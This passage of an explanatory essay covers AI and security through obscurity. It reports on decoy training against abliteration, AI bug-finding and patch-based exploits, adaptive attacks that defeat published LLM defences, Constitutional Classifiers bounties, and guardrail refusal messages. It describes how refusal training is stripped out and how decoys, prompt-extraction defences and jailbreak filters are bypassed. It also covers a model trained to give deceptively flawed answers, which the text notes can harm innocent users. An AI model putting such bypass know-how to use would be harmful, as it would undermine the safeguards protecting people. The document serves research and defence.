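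He can also alter the model. Developers train models to refuse to help with dangerous tasks, such as making a chemical weapon. In an attack called abliteration, he compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to remove it. This takes minutes on a home computer. Altered copies of popular models usually appear online within days of the original's release.

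*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attack will succeed and tries to make the altered model useless. During training, Russinovich simulated abliteration and rewarded the model for giving convincing but wrong answers to dangerous questions while altered. He also trained the unaltered model to keep refusing those questions and to answer ordinary ones normally. Each wrong answer used in training contained one unmarked critical error, such as a wrong quantity or temperature.

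To check that the simulated attack caused the effect, he first taught a model to produce a harmless marker phrase under simulated attack. That model used the phrase in 0.55 per cent of its responses before a real abliteration and 99.98 per cent after one. In a model that learned the phrase in the ordinary way, the rate fell from 78 per cent to 0.14 per cent.

Russinovich then tested the full defence on eight models, and seven met the standard he had set in advance. After abliteration, those seven answered dangerous questions that they had not seen in training. Between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail and a layperson would not know why. Abliterated models without the defence also make mistakes, but their rate of fatal flaws was 27 to 84 percentage points lower. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, did most of the judging.

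He tested the defence against attackers who knew about it, a practice that has become important for AI safeguards in general. He worked out a new abliteration for each defended model instead of reusing the one from training. On one of them, Qwen3-14B, he tried five versions of the attack, and at least nine answers in ten were still flawed. He also looked for a pattern in the model's activity that would switch off the decoys the way abliteration switches off refusals, but he found none, even when he gave the attacker labels that correctly identified the false answers.

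Retraining the model to be more helpful did not remove the decoys either, when the attacker rewarded helpfulness without checking whether the answers were true. In one test, more than half of the retrained model's answers were fatally flawed, but the attacker would have thought he had succeeded because it scored better on his own measure than an undefended model.

Training on outside information weakened the defence much more. Russinovich collected answers to 100 dangerous questions from an altered model of a different family, then trained the defended Qwen3-14B on the questions and unchecked answers. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83 per cent to 30 per cent, not far above the undefended model's 20 per cent. The attacker had to supply information that the defence was meant to deny him, but he could get it from another public model.

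The defence has other limits. It does nothing against ordinary jailbreak prompts, because the decoys are supposed to stay dormant unless somebody edits the weights. It is also useless if the attacker can get an undefended copy of the same model, so a developer has to build it in before the first release. People who innocently use an altered copy may receive false answers without warning, and a wrong answer about a dangerous chemical can itself be dangerous. Russinovich found that 6.9 per cent of the defended models' outputs might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3 per cent of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. He considers making decoys reliably safe an unsolved problem, and says developers should disclose the defence.

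### What decoys lose when tests are cheap

In Gonzalez-Navarro's formula, the hidden transmitter works because jail is a severe penalty. For someone who attacks computers from a country that will not arrest him, *J* is close to zero, and automated tools bring *C* close to zero as well. He will then attack any machine that has some chance of being real. A warning is unlikely to deter him, and wasting his time matters less if he is running many copies of an AI agent at once.

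Decoys can still raise the alarm. If a fifth of the machines on a network are decoys and an intruder picks machines at random, the chance that he accesses ten without hitting a decoy is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. For 20 machines, it is about 1 per cent. An intruder who tests more machines is more likely to be detected, just as a thief is when he steals more cars. The defender has to notice the alarm and respond before the intruder gets what he came for, which is harder against a program that works faster than people do.

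An attacker who can test in private avoids this. If the decoys are a commercial product, he may be able to buy a copy and learn to recognise it, much as researchers took apart a TETRA radio. If he can download an AI model, he can ask it the same question thousands of times on his own computer without alerting the defender.

Russinovich measured what such an attacker could gain. He asked each altered model the same question 64 times, took the most common answer for each critical detail, and combined those answers into a procedure. The voting results below use 24 questions per model, while the single-answer rates use each model's full set of questions kept out of training.

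| Model | Single answers with a fatal flaw | Questions for which voting gave a fully usable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90 per cent | 2 of 24 |
| gemma-4-31B | 86 per cent | 6 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51 per cent | 15 of 24 |

For Qwen3.5-27B, a defence that spoiled half of the individual answers failed on most questions once the attacker could ask repeatedly.

Voting works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right temperature 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. A single answer is probably wrong, but the right temperature will win a vote of 64 answers more than 99 per cent of the time. If the model gives the same wrong temperature 60 per cent of the time, that one will win more than nine times in ten. So a decoy meant for an attacker who can ask repeatedly should always contain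 the same lie. Russinovich designed his training answers with this in mind, and it partly worked on Qwen3-14B. In a larger test on 74 questions, an attacker who accepted only clear winners accepted 15 procedures, ten of which contained a critical error.

Consistency does not protect a decoy from an attacker who can check the answers. When Russinovich gave the attacker a perfect way to check every critical detail in Qwen3-14B's 64 answers, the share of questions with a fully correct procedure rose from 4 per cent to 42 per cent. It did not reach 100 per cent because some correct details never appeared in any answer. For dangerous chemistry, checking may mean slow and risky laboratory work, so the decoys could still hinder an attacker considerably. They would be much less useful in a field such as programming, where an attacker can often check an answer by running it.

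## Source code and patches: what AI bug-finding changes

An AI model that looks for flaws in a program can check each guess by running the program. In spring 2026, two organisations that had been publishing source code, the text programmers write to make a program, hid it because they feared such models. Both had previously accepted the usual argument for open-source software, that strangers who can read the code will find and report its faults.

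### Cal.com and NHS England

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, closed its code in April 2026 after publishing it for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet explained that breaking into a program used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but now anyone could have an AI search public code systematically. He compared open code to "the blueprints to the vault". He also complained that the new AI scanning products each found different flaws, which made it hard to tell what was secure. Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, but it had already rewritten the parts of its commercial service that handle logins and customer data.

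Pumfleet's main example was a 27-year-old flaw that an AI had found in BSD, a family of open-source operating systems. Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* links the flaw to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The example supports Pumfleet's fear of AI, but anyone could have read the faulty code during those 27 years, so like TETRA's clock flaw it shows that a published fault can go unnoticed for decades.

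NHS England, the central body of England's health service, sent its staff guidance note SDLC-8 on 29 April. Its main rule was that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*. A repository is an online store for a project's code and its history. Teams that wanted an exception had to declare it by 6 May and get formal approval. NHS England warned in the note that AI models, and it named Mythos, could read public code in bulk and learn about the design and configuration of NHS systems. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary.

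A warning from outside NHS England apparently prompted the note. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers, reported that a non-profit called the Software Stewardship Lab had used early access to Mythos to find flaws in the NHS's open-source software. Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, told NHS England about them. He said the flaws were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect services used by the public, and that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". People expect open code to attract this kind of help, but NHS England responded by making it harder to give.

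Some security specialists supported the decision. Saif Abed, who runs a cyber security consultancy, told Digital Health News that it was a sensible temporary step, but that he expected NHS England to follow it with a published threat assessment and a funded plan. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), criticises NHS England for not publishing such an assessment.

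The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open, objected on 4 May. In *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), it argued that attackers could still study running systems and existing copies, while independent experts would lose the chance to inspect the code. Terence Eden, who used to lead open-source policy for the NHS, thought the note absurdly broad. He wrote in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that most of the repositories held things like data sets, guidance and internal tools, which could not realistically lead to a security incident. He also pointed out that the NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app without causing any incidents. But that is only one app, released before AI models could search code this well.

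### The government's reply

On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for British public services online, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It told departments to keep code open by default. A department that wants to close some code should first write down who the attacker is, what he would learn from the published code, and how he could realistically use that to do harm. It should keep the exception narrow and review it periodically.

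The service wanted teams to keep passwords and cryptographic keys out of every repository, even private ones. It also wanted them to withhold machines' internal names and addresses, administrators' login pages and the thresholds that trigger security checks, if publishing these would make an attack much easier. Departments following this guidance would publish the design but hide the keys and the sensitive parts of the layout, broadly as Kerckhoffs's principle suggests, whereas SDLC-8 hid the design too.

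The service conceded that reading the source code makes an attacker's work faster and more certain, and that AI may increase this advantage. It judged this small compared with the harm from leaving flaws unrepaired, but gave no figures, citing only "user research". It also argued that closing a repository can hide neglect. If nobody has time to maintain a public service, hiding its code leaves it just as exposed to anyone who probes it.

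OpenSSF reports that by 17 May, estimates of the number of repositories NHS England had closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. NHS England had called the measure temporary, but it was still in place six months later, and Näder (2026) wrote in *Public code does not stay public by itself* on 23 November that there was no sign of a reversal. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from public view since the beginning of September, and about a third of the total had gone since May, including code for vaccinations, screening and health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, and some of those repositories may have disappeared for other reasons.

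### Anderson's symmetry argument

In 2002, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

The argument starts from the way testing improves software. Testers find the easy flaws first, so the remaining ones get harder and harder to find. If testers come across flaw *i* at an average rate of *Eᵢ* per hour, it survives *t* hours of testing with probability exp(−*Eᵢt*). For a program with many flaws, the chance of finding one in the next hour then comes to about

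*K* / *t*,

where *K* depends on how well the programmers wrote the code. If *K* is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing and repair will take about another 10,000 hours to yield its next flaw.

Suppose the owner withholds the source code from everyone, which makes every flaw five times harder to find. The same 10,000 hours of testing then find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours did before, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the source code would find one of them in about 2,000 hours. But he doesn't have the source code either, so he needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as before.

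The result is different if the owner closes the code after a long period of open testing.

| Testing so far (10,000 hours) | When the attacker starts | Hours he needs on average |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 10,000 |
| Closed | Closed | 10,000 |
| Open | Closed | 50,000 |

Cal.com and NHS England were hoping for the result in the last row. In the model, closing the source does give this advantage, but it shrinks as testing continues. After another 10,000 hours of testing, the attacker would need 60,000 hours against the closed program and 20,000 against one that had stayed open. After another million hours, he would need 1.05 million against the closed program and 1.01 million against the open one. The factor of five is at the top of the range that Anderson quotes for mature software in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

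The model assumes that there are many independent flaws, that people find them at random and repair them immediately, and that closing the code slows defenders as much as attackers. Anderson was thinking of products such as Windows, where a few dozen employees test with the source code and then tens of thousands of outside users test without it, so the outsiders soon do most of the testing.

AI may change who does most of the testing, because an owner can run a model on its own code day and night. Closing the code helps in the long run if it slows attackers by a larger factor than it reduces useful testing. If outsiders did four-fifths of that testing and all of them left, slowing attackers fivefold would only offset the loss. If the owner did nearly all of it, closing the code would help. Cal.com therefore has a better case for closing its code than its critics allow, provided that it searches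 the code itself and repairs what it finds. An organisation that closes its code because it can't keep up with repairs benefits much less.

Attackers also need to find only one flaw, an advantage that openness does not remove. Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker finds one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds about a thousand flaws, so the chance that he has found the attacker's is only about one in a thousand. Cheap AI testing helps the defender catch up only if he can use far more of it than the attacker can.

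Flaws are not always independent, and finding one can lead to others. The processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs had been around for about 20 years, but hardly anyone outside the industry had studied them. After the first attacks were published in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and within a few years Anderson considered the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept outsiders away from the whole family of products until then.

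### Programs without source code, and copies that survive

Eden claimed that AI tools work just as well on software whose source code is secret. If so, the factor in Anderson's model would be close to one and hiding the code would achieve nothing. The evidence suggests the factor has shrunk, but not to nearly one.

Anyone who buys a program gets it in compiled form, as machine instructions without the names and comments that help people understand source code. A decompiler can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but the result is hard to read. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could work from compiled code in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They chose 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had repaired in early 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models received the compiled program from before and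 after each repair, a decompiled version, public lists of function names and Microsoft's short description of the flaw.

Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and crashed the machine. For eight of them, it also built a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. The other models built none, though three triggered between 13 and 15 of the flaws. Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its model is powerful, but their test was reasonably strict because they reran every exploit on a fresh machine and looked for cheating.

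This was still easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the models could see what Microsoft had changed. The evidence for unknown flaws is weaker. Stanley's *The Zero-Day Machine* summarises Anthropic's own account of Mythos's work on closed-source programs. The model reconstructed plausible source code, searched it for flaws and checked them against the original program. Anthropic reported finding ways to crash servers remotely, take over smartphones and gain extra privileges on desktop computers. It did not provide an independent comparison of results on the same program with and without its source code, which would be needed to estimate Anderson's factor.

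Cal.com's service and many NHS services run on their owners' machines, so an attacker can't get even the compiled program. He can only send requests and study the replies, and the owner may notice. Aitel, in his argument with Swire, accepted this situation as an exception. Hiding the source code of such a service therefore deprives an attacker of more than hiding the source code of Windows does, but tests on compiled programs are of little use in estimating how much more.

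NHS England had already published the code it wanted to withdraw. Eden arranged for a backup of every NHS repository, and the licences allow people to republish the copies. The Government Digital Service warned that researchers or attackers may have copied even obscure repositories. Withdrawal can only protect code written afterwards, so it becomes more useful as the code changes. If a team rewrote a fifth of its code every year, about half of an attacker's copy would still be accurate after three years. Flaws in that half would be as easy to find as before, but outsiders who wanted to help could no longer tell whether anyone had fixed them.

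### How a repair reveals the flaw

A patch is a defensive update that repairs a flaw, but it has to reach every user, and some users may be attackers. Anyone with both the old and the new version can compare them and study only the parts that differ. If the repair changes ten lines of a million-line program, the comparison removes nearly all of the search. The change often also shows what was wrong, as when the new version checks the length of a message and the old one did not. The attacker then targets machines that have not yet been patched.

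Working out from a patch how to attack the flaw it fixes used to take experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues recall that WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Computer owners who installed patches within a few weeks were therefore usually safe.

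To measure how much AI speeds up this work, Xiao and colleagues also gave their models 18 repairs to the part of the Firefox browser that runs code in web pages. Firefox is open source, so the models could read the changes directly. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview on both sets of flaws.

| | Firefox (source code available) | Windows (compiled code only) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tried | 18 | 21 |
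| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to trigger them all | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Complete exploits | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit was ready in just under an hour, and all eight were ready in about 12 hours. These times use the quickest of three attempts at each flaw and are measured as if work on all the flaws had begun at once. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

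A criminal would need to do more than this. The Firefox test used the browser's code engine without the rest of the browser, and each Windows exploit works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. The criminal must also find victims and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to be the step that needed the rarest skills, and Anthropic's weaker models can now do some of it. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released to the public, built two of the Firefox exploits when the researchers switched off its safeguards.

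Firefox also shows a disadvantage of developing software in public. Its maker, Mozilla, adds fixes to the public source code before shipping them to users, and for the flaws in the test the median gap was 19 days. Mythos could have produced an exploit within an hour of a fix appearing, when ordinary users could not yet install it. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates. An open-source project could also withhold security fixes until the update is ready, which would remove attackers' head start while keeping the rest of the code public.

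Owners of other software install patches much more slowly than Firefox users do. Xiao and colleagues say that Microsoft's automatic patching service for businesses, probably one of the faster ones, takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* quotes an estimate by Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against this problem, that the industry takes 55 days on average to install a patch.

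A rough calculation shows why faster exploits matter. If machines install a patch at a steady rate over 60 days, half of them are still vulnerable when an exploit is ready on day 30. If the exploit is ready on day 1, 98 per cent are vulnerable, and the machines' total exposure time is almost four times as long. To get back to the old level of exposure, owners would have to finish patching in about 17 days.

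### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

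Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects for bugs, and it publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures for reports and fixes to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
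| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after open-source projects. The share of reported flaws they had fixed doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number reported and not known to be fixed tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Finding flaws had become much quicker than repairing them. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

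The May figure for possible flaws covers Mythos Preview alone, while the November figure covers all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had also removed many duplicates from the November count, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). By November, security firms hired by Anthropic had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94 per cent of them real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without that check, so some will be false alarms. The true number of repairs may be higher than the count, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But a fix counts once the maintainer has released it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

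Outsiders have found the figures hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted in June that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 findings then on its list. The Council asked AI companies to publish summaries that would not help an attacker, such as the kinds of flaw found and the cost of finding them.

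Anthropic's partial answer is to publish a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, so publishing it does not show attackers where to look. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash, and a match proves that Anthropic has not changed the description since listing the hash. Outsiders still cannot judge whether the flaw is real or serious until they see the details.

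### Why people delay disclosure

Anthropic withholds the details under a convention called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Many organisations ask for something similar. For instance, NHS England's *Security vulnerability disclosure policy* asks people who report a flaw to coordinate any publication with it after the repair.

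The deadline exists because maintainers and vendors may do nothing without one. Anderson's group once gave a company nine months, which the company spent arguing over which department was to blame. Ashish Arora and colleagues found that immediate disclosure brings more attacks but also makes vendors issue patches sooner, according to Nizovtsev and Thursby's *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*. Using a separate model, Arora's group concluded that neither publishing at once nor staying silent for ever is best for society.

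Silence protects users only until somebody else finds the same flaw. In Nizovtsev and Thursby's own model, *B* malicious and *W* well-meaning people each find the flaw at a rate *r*, so the average wait for the next discovery is

1 / ((*B* + *W*) · *r*).

If 1,000 people each have a one in 100,000 chance of finding a flaw on a given day, it will take 100 days on average for someone to find it, slightly longer than the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. If AI makes each of them ten times as effective, the average falls to ten days, and someone will probably find the flaw before the 90 days are up.

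Nobody has measured how far this has happened. Palo Alto Networks said its AI system found 14,090 flaws in open-source projects, of which only 85 matched publicly known flaws. Most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after the system found them, so other people sometimes find the same flaw within weeks. The small overlap suggests that there are still far more flaws than anyone is finding, though other finders may also be keeping their discoveries quiet. Help Net Security points out that the company named none of the affected projects, so nobody can check its figures.

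The main reason to delay publishing a flaw's details is that owners take weeks to install patches, and until they do, the details help attackers. If every machine were patched immediately, same-day publication would do little harm. Anderson mentions a more disturbing argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla. If a program has a great many unrelated flaws, fixing one hardly makes it safer, but revealing it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack, so disclosing and fixing a flaw could do more harm than good. This argument assumes that attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves, which was easier to believe before AI could search for flaws.

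AI has also weakened the part of the convention that calls for another 45 days of silence after a patch comes out. That silence made sense while attackers struggled to work out the flaw from the patch. In the Firefox test, Mythos built exploits for eight of the 18 flaws when given the patches but not Mozilla's descriptions of the flaws. Silence can no longer give owners several weeks to install a patch safely, though it may still hinder attackers with weaker models and may have protected the other ten flaws for a while.

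Project Glasswing delays access to both the AI model and the flaws it finds. Anthropic argued in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, and that others would soon build models as capable. Restricting access could therefore give defenders a head start but not permanent protection. Large companies that repair their own software are in the best position to use that head start. A volunteer with hundreds of unread reports gains less, and so does a hospital that can't restart its equipment whenever a patch arrives.

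The right delay before publishing a fix depends on who installs it. An organisation that runs its own web service can repair the service and publish the corrected code an hour later, so it has little reason to hide the code permanently. Medical devices and factory controls are the hardest case, because their owners may wait months for a maintenance window and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, connect fewer systems to the internet and watch for unusual behaviour. These precautions still help when an attacker understands the flaw before the owner has repaired it.

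## AI model safeguards tested by attackers who know the design

Developers can often fix a flaw in an ordinary program by correcting a few lines, but they cannot fix a language model this way because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. They therefore rely on several safeguards at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters, separate programs that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. If the model can use tools, for example to send email or move money, developers can also limit what it may do and have another program approve each action.

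AI model safeguards have to stop jailbreak attempts by users and prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else.

Attackers differ in how much they know. Someone who uses a model over the internet may see only its answers, or sometimes also the probabilities it gave to other possible words. If the developer has published a paper on the safeguards, the attacker can read the design as well. Someone who has the weights can also rehearse attacks on their own copy, without the developer's filters.

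Few of these safeguards have anything like a cipher key. The nearest equivalent is the exact contents of a filter, which the developer can replace by training a new one. Training a filter takes longer than changing a password, and the new filter may have the same weakness.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is built for one particular defence and revised according to how that defence responds. Researchers learned to test with such attacks in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a model misidentify it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences against such changes. Seven worked largely by making it hard to calculate which changes would fool the model, a kind of obscurity built into the defence. The three researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. In *On Adaptive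 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers of language model defences have mostly failed to test them against attackers who adapt to the design. The designers instead used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences and fitted an attack to each. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Against two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the prompt, the success rate rose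 from as little as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to over 95 per cent with adaptive ones. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

Nasr and colleagues assume, citing Kerckhoffs, that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. But their results don't show that the defences failed because attackers knew how they worked. Against three defences that add instructions to the prompt, the successful attacks were of the same types that work when there is no defence. An attacker who had never heard of these defences could have beaten them, so hiding them would have gained little. Secrecy would mainly have kept customers from learning that the defences were weak, as happened with TETRA's TEA1.

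The study tested each defence alone, whereas developers usually combine several, and it deliberately ignored how much work an attack takes. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) give some idea of that work in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a model's private instructions and had a second AI system try to extract them. The attacking system saw only the model's answers, made ten attempts per round and used the results to plan the next round.

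| Defence | Approximate attempts before a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 390 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 490 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 840 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 2,470 |
| Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt | 2,770 |
| Filtering the output | No leak in three runs of 5,000 |

The first five figures each come from a single campaign, so their order may be partly due to chance. When the researchers stopped after 250 attempts, these defences had leaked only in part, and a less patient tester might have approved some of them. Attackers who did not know the design therefore needed at most a few thousand attempts, which a program can make unattended.

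The output filter blocks any answer that contains text from the private instructions. Deep and colleagues conclude that only this kind of defence can be trusted, but most of them work for Swept AI, whose product they recommend in the paper. The scoring also favoured the filter. It counted a leak only if the answer contained the exact text of a secret, the persona's name or a run of words from the instructions, which is much the same text that the filter blocks. A disguised secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The paper also has evidence for combining defences. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but none scored high enough to have included a secret.

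### Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can write a filter for a known password, but no list of phrases covers everything that could help someone make a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a pair of filters that Anthropic built to address this problem. The company lists the topics it permits and forbids in a document it calls a constitution. A model without safety training then writes example questions and answers on both kinds of topic, and Anthropic trains the filters on these. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

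The paper includes the constitutions, the training method and the templates that present text to the filters, but it omits some details "to preserve system security". Anthropic also keeps the filters on its own servers, so an attacker can't test them without sending requests to the company.

The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer on each of ten steps would get all ten only about 0.6 per cent of the time, assuming the steps are independent and he can't keep retrying.

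Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard, told them its architecture and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

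The testers reported what appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from an installation error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter flagged a problem. Some of the highest-scoring attempts mainly exploited the automatic grading, which rewarded long answers and harmless rewordings of the questions. The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In automated tests it blocked 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without the filters.

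In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and four passed every level, one of them with a single universal jailbreak. This version was practical to use, which may have made it easier to beat than one that refused nearly half of people's requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found attacks the original filters missed, in which the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that checks the answer together with the request. To save compute, it then had a lightweight filter check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better filter. In the final version, the lightweight filter reads the model's own internal activity,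 so it needs almost no extra compute.

In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Single filter that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
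| Cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 |

The final version certainly needs less computation, and it refuses only 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. The evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker. At the original filters' failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The test questions and bounties also changed between rounds. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme had used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the previous version. No such finding appears for the final version.

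It is hard to show that any of these failures depended on publication. The installation error was not part of the published design. The weakness in the original pair of filters did follow from that design, because the output filter did not receive the request. Anthropic also wrote in the 2025 paper that it had trained the input filter to catch requests for disguised answers, which could have helped a careful reader find the weakness. But the invited testers learned the architecture directly from Anthropic, and anyone who probed the system long enough might have noticed the weakness.

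Anthropic benefited most from paying people to attack the system and telling them how it worked, which it could have done without publishing anything. The public papers let outsiders judge the company's claims. Readers can see, for example, that the prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack was unusable. The papers also let other developers copy the method.

### How much a refusal should reveal

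None of these studies gave the design to some attackers and kept it from others. The closest experiment concerns a much smaller disclosure, the message that a safeguard sends when it blocks something. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that must get every action approved by a guardrail, which is itself a language model. If the guardrail rejects an action, the agent needs the reason so that it can finish the job properly, but an attacker who can read the conversation sees the same message.

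In their example, a user asks an agent to adjust his rent payment according to the landlord's notices. A notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. If the guardrail blocks the payment without explanation, it stops the theft, but the agent also gives up on adjusting the rent. If the guardrail's message explains that a new account must appear in two payment records, the attacker learns what to forge. A better message says that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment without the attacker learning of a condition he could fake.

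FORK trains a guardrail to write such messages. It trains the guardrail against an attacking model that reads every refusal, and after each round it revises both sides' written rules based on what worked. The training used only 65 pairs, each matching a legitimate task with a harmful one in the same setting so that the guardrail can't succeed by refusing everything.

Man and colleagues then tested the finished rules on 474 new scenarios in which an attacker interferes with a genuine user's request. Averaged over three agents, attacks succeeded in 78.4 per cent of scenarios with no guardrail and 14.1 per cent with FORK. The best of three rival guardrails reduced the rate to 55 per cent. When there was no attack, the agents completed 87.1 per cent of their tasks with FORK and 87.6 per cent without a guardrail.

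Most of the fall from 78.4 to 14.1 per cent comes from a guardrail that judges actions well. To isolate the effect of the message, the researchers compared several versions on one agent, with a weaker model as the guardrail.

| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, with a fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, with an explanation | 39.3% | 60.1% |
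| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The untrained guardrail's explanations raised attack success by nine percentage points and the agent's task completion by only 1.5. Its instructions already told it not to reveal how it detects attacks, so a general warning to be discreet was not enough. FORK's messages were almost as safe as a fixed refusal and considerably more useful. With a stronger model as the guardrail and the same learned rules, the agent completed 60.1 per cent of its tasks with a fixed refusal and 86.1 per cent with the learned messages. Attack success was about 22 per cent with both.

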